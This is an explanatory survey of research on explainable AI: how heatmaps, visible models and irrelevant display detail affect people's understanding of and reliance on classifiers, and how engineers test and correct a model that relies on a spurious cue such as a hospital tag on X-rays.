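Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because heatmaps don't show what the model responds to in the highlighted parts. Their evidence is that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this explanation. But Colin and colleagues used only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result. The fox network may also have followed no simple rule that people could learn, since the researchers chose a pair of classes on which it made many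 errors.

There was no sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful. Some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. But the methods also differed in sharpness and complexity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### Explanations of known correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by building explanations whose correctness they could set. Each curve they generated was a 200-point random walk with a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) added. A simulated AI classified each curve by that peak or valley. The random walk had ups and downs of similar size, so people could not pick out the added one by eye.

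A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. The highlighted part overlapped the real peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups the participant was in. Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the class, because peaks and valleys could occur anywhere. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5.

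| Overlap with the real cause | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of ten points or more between 70% and 55%, and they take the overall pattern to suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because accuracy at 70% was only 4.4 points above chance and had little room to fall. A steady decline to chance fits the results about as well.

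In the first group, which saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others were close to chance. The group's mean of 69% is what would result if the 23 had averaged 92% and the other 28 had guessed. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

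Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named localised peaks or valleys when asked what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 gave that answer. Nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it.

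People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (.28 to .43), but the correlations were mostly near zero when they were not. Practitioners rarely know how correct an explanation is, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

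### A visible model of apartment prices

A model that people can read directly has no separate explanation to get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how much this helps in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Their simplest model predicted New York apartment prices in dollars:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

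In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either this model or an eight-feature version, with the weights visible or hidden, or had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for all but one apartment. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price.

People predicted the two-feature model's output best when they could see its weights, but they did worst when they could see the weights of the eight-feature model. Seeing the weights therefore helps people predict a model's output only if the model is simple enough to work out in their heads.

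Simulating the model better did not lead people to use it better. They followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, and would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predictions. They reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *trust* (psychological confidence in a system) from *reliance* (depending on it in practice). Here trust rose slightly, with no measurable change in reliance.

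The last apartments tested whether people would notice a large pricing error. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The effect was small. According to the published tables, seeing the weights accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price, and about 3% in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

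The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model. It measured their *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from their first estimate u<sub>1</sub> to the model's prediction m that they moved in their final estimate u<sub>2</sub>:

weight of advice = |u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>| / |m − u<sub>1</sub>|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. In this experiment, visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the unusual prices.

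Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message pointing out the combination. These people corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. This fits the distraction explanation, although such a direct hint might have helped whatever the cause.

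The participants judged one apartment at a time, whereas an engineer can look for apartments that the model will misprice. The researchers did this when they designed the experiment, after they saw the weight of $350,000 per bathroom and realised that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices. A visible model may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses in advance than for checking a prediction that someone has already seen.

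### Irrelevant detail and unearned trust

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani tested whether a display with more content can cause over-reliance. "Trust junk" is explanatory content that raises trust without helping people assess the model.

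Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate on the records of 20,000 law candidates, which sounds impressive until one knows that predicting a pass for everybody would be 94.8% accurate. In the study, 83 people recruited online reviewed eight candidates and said whether each would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. The groups differed in what else they saw:

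- The baseline group of 28 people saw nothing more.
- A group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- A group of 28 saw the accuracy statistics, charts comparing the candidate's grades and other features with everyone else's, and profiles of three similar candidates.

The people with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, against 69.5% in the other two groups combined. They also accepted more of its errors (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. Calculated from the published test statistics, the display's share of the variation was about 14% for agreement and 11% for trust. These effects are substantial, but groups of 28 are too small to estimate their size precisely.

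The evidence on fairness is weaker. People shown either of the fuller displays rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 in the baseline group). This difference was significant at the 5% level, but the other three fairness questions showed no significant effect, and the result might not remain significant after correcting for the four tests. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Nobody in any group fully identified the rule.

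The added information, which Correll and colleagues describe as correct but irrelevant, was also selective. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man. The charts of grades implied that the model used grades. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detailed display can lead people to support a bad model, but it does not separate the effect of the quantity of information from that of misleading choices about what to show. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust.

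### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a more favourable result in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

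Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In an invented example, an AI gets 20% of mazes wrong, and each wrong answer costs a person 50 cents. Checking every answer would save her an average of 10 cents per maze. If she values the effort of checking at 15 cents per maze, she will accept the AI's answers unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 4 cents makes checking worthwhile. If the explanation is as hard to check as the maze is to solve, it does not help, which they think is why many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations.

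This helps to explain the difference from the trust junk experiment. A person can compare a proposed route with the maze in front of her. The charts of grades gave people more to read but no way to check whether a candidate would pass the bar exam, or whether the model had used the grades. The apartment study falls in between, because people could use the weights to work out why the price was so high, but they first had to notice the three bathrooms.

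Another approach is to make people think before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a forced wait and similar measures reduced over-reliance. The measures also made people reject more correct answers, and people disliked the versions that worked best.

### The role of prior intuition

In the maze, people could see whether an answer was right, but in most tasks they have to judge an explanation by what they already believe. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that how much an explanation helps depends largely on this prior knowledge.

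Let f(X) be the right answer for an input X and g(X) the model's answer. The model is wrong when f(X) ≠ g(X). Methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients compute an explanation from the model g and the input X. Once g and X are fixed, the explanation contains no further information about f. Two results follow for a person who has no intuitions about the task:

1. If she has not seen the model's answer, the explanation can help her predict it.
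2. If she has seen the model's answer, the explanation cannot help her work out the right answer or tell whether the model is wrong.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic but knows no human language. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the link makes sense. The first result concerns what a perfectly rational reader could learn. The participants who studied random curves were in much the same position as the alien, and fewer than half of them learned to predict well, even with fully correct heatmaps.

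A person who knows the task can apply two kinds of intuition. An engineer judges *relevance* when they see a highlighted copyright tag and know that it has nothing to do with horses. A doctor judges *mechanism*, or how an input ought to affect the output, when they see that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death and know that it should raise the risk. In both cases, the explanation shows what the model does, and the person recognises from their own knowledge that it is wrong.

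Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition by asking 242 people to use a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. A simulated model gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two features. Some participants saw the features' names and others saw only "feature A" and "feature B". People who didn't see the names had no basis for judging the prediction and agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who did.

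Seventy of the people who saw the names believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When the model's prediction fitted those beliefs and the display highlighted education, they agreed with the model in 127 of 140 answers (91%). When the predictions were the same but the display highlighted age, they agreed in 117 of 140 (84%), seven points less. When the prediction contradicted what they would have guessed, agreement fell to 25% or less. People judged the model mostly by whether its prediction matched their expectations, and the explanation had a modest additional effect. The incomes were invented, so the experiment couldn't measure whether anyone judged the model more accurately.

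These findings limit what a practitioner can conclude when a display looks sensible. It may only mean that the highlighted features match her expectations, which is more informative when those expectations are accurate. They usually are for photographs of animals, because she knows what a horse looks like, but for loan defaults or gene activity she may know little more than she could learn from the model's training data.

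A display can also look wrong when the model has found a real pattern. In one set of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, because people who invent a review tend to name the city but leave out details such as the street. An engineer who removed the word because it looked irrelevant would make the model worse on these reviews, though she might make it better on reviews of hotels elsewhere.

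The formal argument considers only people's intuitions about the task and omits their general knowledge about models. Someone who knows that models tend to be wrong more often when their confidence is low can use a displayed confidence of 51% without understanding the subject. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding information about errors to explanations. A display could show, for instance, that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. To compute that figure, someone has to collect reviews whose true labels are known and count the model's errors on them.

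## Testing a reading and correcting the model

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on something irrelevant can change the input and check whether the output changes as she predicted. If it does, she has to correct the model and test it again, because a correction can make the feature importance displays look right while the fault remains.

### A hospital tag on chest X-rays

Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy", and a heatmap highlights a hospital tag in the corner of several images. The classifier may be relying on the tag. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites two studies of models that used such tags when diagnosing pneumonia. The counts below are invented.

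The engineer first writes down a prediction that the test could prove wrong. If the tag pushes the classifier towards "pneumonia", then adding it to untagged X-rays of healthy patients should change at least 30% of the labels, and adding a blank patch of the same size should change far fewer. A difference of less than five percentage points between the two will count against her reading. She sets these limits before seeing the result because afterwards she could easily accept a small difference as confirmation.

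To test her suspicion, she takes 200 untagged X-rays of healthy patients that she has not seen before and that the classifier labels correctly. The images that made her suspicious are unsuitable because they show ill patients with a tag, and a classifier that uses only the lungs would also label them "pneumonia".

She pastes the tag into one copy of each X-ray and the blank patch into another, and leaves every other pixel unchanged. Because she compares two copies of the same X-ray, differences between patients can't explain the result. The blank patch shows how much any pasted object disturbs the classifier.

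She trains two more classifiers to learn what a large or small effect looks like. For one, she paints over the tags in the training images. For the other, she puts a tag on every pneumonia image and on none of the healthy ones.

| Classifier | Labels changed by the tag, out of 200 | Labels changed by the blank patch, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | 124 | 6 |
| Trained without tags | 7 | 5 |
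| Trained to depend on the tag | 186 | 8 |

The tag changed 62% of the labels and the blank patch changed 3%, so the prediction holds by a wide margin. With 200 images, the 62% is uncertain by about seven points either way. The tag hardly affects the classifier trained without tags, and the test does detect the fault in the classifier trained to depend on the tag. If the tag had changed only ten of that second classifier's labels, the engineer should have suspected her own edit, since she might have pasted the tag at the wrong size.

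She should also try the reverse edit. Suppose she covers the tag on 100 correctly labelled X-rays of ill patients, and 45 labels change to "healthy". At a hospital that doesn't use tags, the classifier might miss nearly half of such patients.

Adebayo and colleagues used an 85% threshold, which suits experiments that need clear-cut cases, but an engineer deciding whether to release a model has reason to stop at 62%.

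The test doesn't show which part of the tag matters. It also checks only a cue that somebody already suspects, and people rarely discover an unsuspected cue from displays. When changing one column in a table of data would create impossible records, it is safer to change correlated columns together or to compare real records that differ mainly in the suspected feature.

### Correcting misreadings in the interface

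Some readings can be rejected without an experiment because the display can't support them. An ICE curve, for example, doesn't show how much a feature contributed to an applicant's present score, yet people often assume that the feature with the steepest curve is the most important.

Designers have tried to prevent such mistakes by letting people ask for more information. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a 2018 proposal for interactive explanation, describes a hypothetical user who worries that a classifier of dogs and fish is relying on the background. The user asks to see the training images that most influenced the prediction.

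Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that more information does not always correct a misreading. They interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores requests for a higher credit limit. Participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual and ICE curves for one applicant, and answered questions that each display could only partly answer. All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of the ICE curves. Four used the sign or size of an importance score to judge what would happen if the feature changed.

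The researchers then put all three displays on one screen. Participants often stayed with their favourite display and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that fetched the right display for each question did not reliably help either, because its answers never explained what was wrong with the earlier inference.

Explanation Navigator, the system they built in response, adds that missing step. It has a short description of each display: its purpose, how the software computes it, and which conclusions it can't support. When someone asks a question, the system takes four steps:

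1. A language model works out what the person wants to know.
2. It compares this with the description of the display on the screen.
3. If the display can't answer the question, the reply explains why. For ICE curves, it explains that the software varies one feature and keeps the others fixed, which reveals the response to a change but not the feature's contribution to the current score.
4. The system shows a display that can answer the question and explains why it is suitable.

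Ordinary software computes the displays, which reduces the risk that the language model will make up their values.

In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. One group had only the display and a short note on what it communicates. Another used a version of the system that stopped after the third step, and a third group used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The percentages of correct answers were:

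| Group | SHAP, unanswerable questions | ICE, unanswerable questions | SHAP, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display and note | 28.7 | 16.4 | 67.6 |
| Told why the display can't answer | 49.7 | 34.3 | 79.2 |
| Full system | 65.7 | 60.6 | 80.4 |

People seem to have learned something about the displays, because their scores on the answerable questions rose. Those scores would have fallen if people had simply chosen "cannot tell" more often, as they might after hearing repeatedly that a display can't answer their question.

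The size of the gain is less certain. The system's descriptions included misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of misreading. The chatbot groups also had to ask at least ten questions during practice and spent about five to six minutes longer on the study. For SHAP scores, the published overall accuracies are 49.3% for the first group and 76.0% for the third, but the figures in the table give 44.3% and 71.6%. The order of the groups is the same either way. Most participants knew little about AI, and Xuan and colleagues leave tests with experts to future work.

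### Dropping features and editing curves

When a reading is correct and the model is at fault, the simplest remedy is to remove the feature and retrain. For example, the engineer could paint over the corner of every X-ray, both in training and in use. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) found that most of the seven data scientists they studied already fixed strange patterns by changing the input features. One dropped features whose curves made no sense to domain experts, and another worked with a legal team that decided which features to keep. A third trained several models and chose one that was accurate and had learned the expected trends.

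Removing a feature also removes whatever is useful in it. An additive model's prediction is a sum of one curve per feature, so people can change just the part of a curve that looks wrong. Wang and colleagues built *GAM Changer* for such edits. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect or force it to rise or fall steadily.

The last of these tools makes the smallest change that removes every reversal. If four neighbouring intervals have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 4 and contain equal numbers of patients, it replaces both the 3 and the 2 with 2.5. After each edit, the software recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the people in the selected part of the curve, and for any subgroup the user chooses. It also shows other features on which the affected people are unusual, and keeps a history where users can explain and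 undo their edits.

The team edited the pneumonia model with a physician. The predicted risk of death fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. A few unusual patients may have caused the drop, so the team raised the predicted risk to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 records on the screen, and the software showed that these patients were disproportionately women. The edit made two predictions wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The team also deleted the effect of asthma, which had lowered the predicted risk.

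Accuracy can't show whether the asthma edit was right, because the records reflect the extra care that asthma patients received. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative, since asthma might warrant a higher risk than average, and say that further experiments are needed. When a physician on the team edited a model of sepsis in children, the changes reflected a preference for false alarms over missed cases. In prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, someone using the same tools might edit the curves in the opposite direction.

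Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model and disagreed about what to fix. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, then levelled off and later fell. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, perhaps because people without debts have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five flattened it anyway, one because he did not want to penalise people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth would not change it without asking finance experts.

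All seven participants gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment. Wang and colleagues had recruited them through the website of a library for additive models, which probably attracted people who already liked such models. They did not measure whether the participants' edits produced better models.

### Penalizing attributions

A neural network has no separate curve to edit. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had people mark irrelevant parts of the input, and trained the network to have small gradients there. Training minimises

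L = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> × ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the second term, A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if a person has marked input feature d as irrelevant for example n and 0 if not. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the second and third terms.

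With λ<sub>1</sub> = 1,000, a marked tag pixel with a gradient of 0.3 adds 1,000 × 0.3² = 90 to the loss, while an unmarked lung pixel adds nothing, however large its gradient. Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features rather than reward relevant ones, because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on normal digits.

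In another test, they combined flower measurements with cancer data in one table. An ordinary network scored 92%, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing the measurements barely changed the score.

These results are convincing because the researchers changed the cue rather than relying on cleaner heatmaps. But they had planted the cue and knew where it was. An engineer may need more effort to mark the cue, though in a simple colour task about 50 marked images (0.2% of the training data) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

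Choosing λ<sub>1</sub> is also difficult. If the validation images contain the same tag as the training images, a model that uses the tag will score well on them, and the engineer may choose too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large.

They also propose a method for cases where nobody knows which features to mark as irrelevant. The software trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to use other features. An expert can then compare the resulting models. On the digits, the second network did not rely on the squares, but some later ones did.

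### Correcting explanations during training

In *explanatory interactive learning*, a person corrects the model's explanations while it is still training. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, review this work and describe explanations as a way for people to control a model as well as to understand it. An early system, CAIPI, appears in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* by Teso and Kersting (2018). It repeats three steps:

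1. The software chooses an unlabelled example and displays the model's prediction with a LIME explanation.
2. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have mattered.
3. The software makes copies of the example with the marked parts altered and the label unchanged, and adds them to the training data.

For the X-rays, these copies would show the same lungs with different tags or none, all labelled "pneumonia". This method works with any kind of model, unlike a gradient penalty.

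Teso and Kersting surveyed 17 students who watched sessions in which a classifier learned from feedback. When the sessions included explanations that approached the correct rule, the share of students who answered "yes" to a question about trusting the classifier almost doubled, to 65% (11 of 17). To measure how corrections affected the models, the researchers used simulated users who always gave correct labels, so those experiments can't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

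Other systems let users make different corrections. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes EluciDebug, in which users change the weights of features. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) presents a text classifier that explains each prediction with typical examples, which users can remove, replace or shorten. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues extended explanatory interactive learning to deep networks.

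### When users repeat what the data showed them

People usually look at the training data, or at statistics from it, before they give feedback, so their feedback may repeat the noise in the data. Daee and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts from the words of a product review whether the reviewer liked the product. By chance, the word "blue" is common in the favourable training reviews, and the display shows an 80% probability that the word is relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. A user with no opinion of her own sees this and also answers 80%. Both figures come from the same coincidence in the training reviews, but if the software treats her answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds (4 × 4 = 16) and raises the probability to 94%.

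Daee and colleagues correct this by modelling the user. They assume that she combines the display with her own knowledge in a simple, rational way, so the software can infer from her answer what she already knew. In the example, the software divides the odds in her answer by the odds on the display. This gives 4 / 4 = 1, so she has added nothing. If she had answered 95%, or 19 to 1, her own contribution would be 19 / 4 = 4.75.

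In an experiment, 48 participants graded how relevant words were to the sentiment of a text, and the correction improved the resulting model's predictions. But the method assumes that users take the displayed statistics into account. If someone ignores the display and gives an answer of 80% based on her own expertise, dividing by the displayed odds removes her knowledge. Asking for people's opinions before they see any statistics would avoid this problem, though they may find it hard to judge hundreds of words without them.

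### How a corrected model can keep the fault

When an engineer removes a cue, the model may switch to another that carries the same information. Suppose the hospital that uses the tag also has a scanner that leaves a grey border. After the engineer removes the tag and retrains the classifier, it can use the border instead, just as the bank's model could use the second employment column once the first was removed. Adding the tag no longer changes the labels, and the heatmap no longer highlights it, but the labels still depend on the hospital. To detect this, she has to repeat the test with the border, or check accuracy on ill patients from other hospitals and healthy patients from this one.

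The same thing can happen inside a network. *BiasFlow* (2026) compares three ways to make a face-photograph classifier less dependent on an activation direction that represents an irrelevant attribute. One only requires the boundary between classes not to depend on that direction, so the classifier's last layer can still get the same information from other directions. Another suppresses variation along the direction, which reduced the paper's measure of bias the most but also removed useful information and lowered accuracy on the worst-served group. The comparison used a single training run, so it doesn't establish which method is generally best.

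A network can also satisfy an attribution penalty without changing its behaviour. Let t be the strength of the tag in an image, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a full tag. Suppose the tag adds nothing to the log-odds of pneumonia up to t = 0.4, and its effect then rises steadily to 4 at t = 0.6 and stays there. Every training image has either no tag or a full one, and the gradient with respect to t is zero in both cases. The penalty is therefore zero, but adding a full tag still raises the predicted risk from 10% to 86%.

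Ghitu and colleagues address this weakness by replacing the gradient at the image itself with the largest gradient nearby:

λ × max<sub>‖ξ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m marks the irrelevant parts, ξ is a change to them, and ε is the largest change allowed. In the example, a search that starts at t = 0 with ε = 0.5 reaches the slope between 0.4 and 0.6, where the gradient is 20, and the penalty becomes large. An exact search is impractical for big networks, so they sample changes at random, search with gradients or calculate an upper limit. They report about 20% fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods, and find that marking a fifth of the training examples could be enough.

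Even a successful change to the heatmap may not fix the problem. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with masks of the regions experts considered important. The networks did better on data that differed from the training data, but the size of the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the attributions had moved towards the marked regions. One possible reason is that some faults are not confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's images are darker, for example, the cue is in every pixel, including those of the lungs, so nobody can mark it as a separate region.

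A newer approach penalises a network's dependence on an internal feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this on bird pictures where the background always matched the type of bird. Their models reached the highest accuracy attainable, even on the group they classified least accurately. They report a similar result on chest X-rays, where they used a sparse autoencoder to identify the spurious concepts automatically.

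They also tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations, could still detect the concept after training. A probe fitted before the correction may fail because the concept has moved to another direction, and in most settings a newly fitted probe detected it again. Some methods of erasing a concept prevent any linear probe from detecting it, but the spread of the activations still depends on it. For example, an activation might always be 0 without a tag and, equally often, 2 or −2 with one. Its average is 0 in both cases, but its square is 0 without the tag and 4 with it.

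A probe alone cannot show whether the correction worked, because the network can represent the tag without using it, and a probe that finds nothing may be too simple to detect it. The engineer therefore has to paste the tag into 200 new X-rays. If it changes about as many labels as a blank patch does, and pasting in the grey border has no effect either, she has direct evidence that the classifier no longer depends on these two cues.
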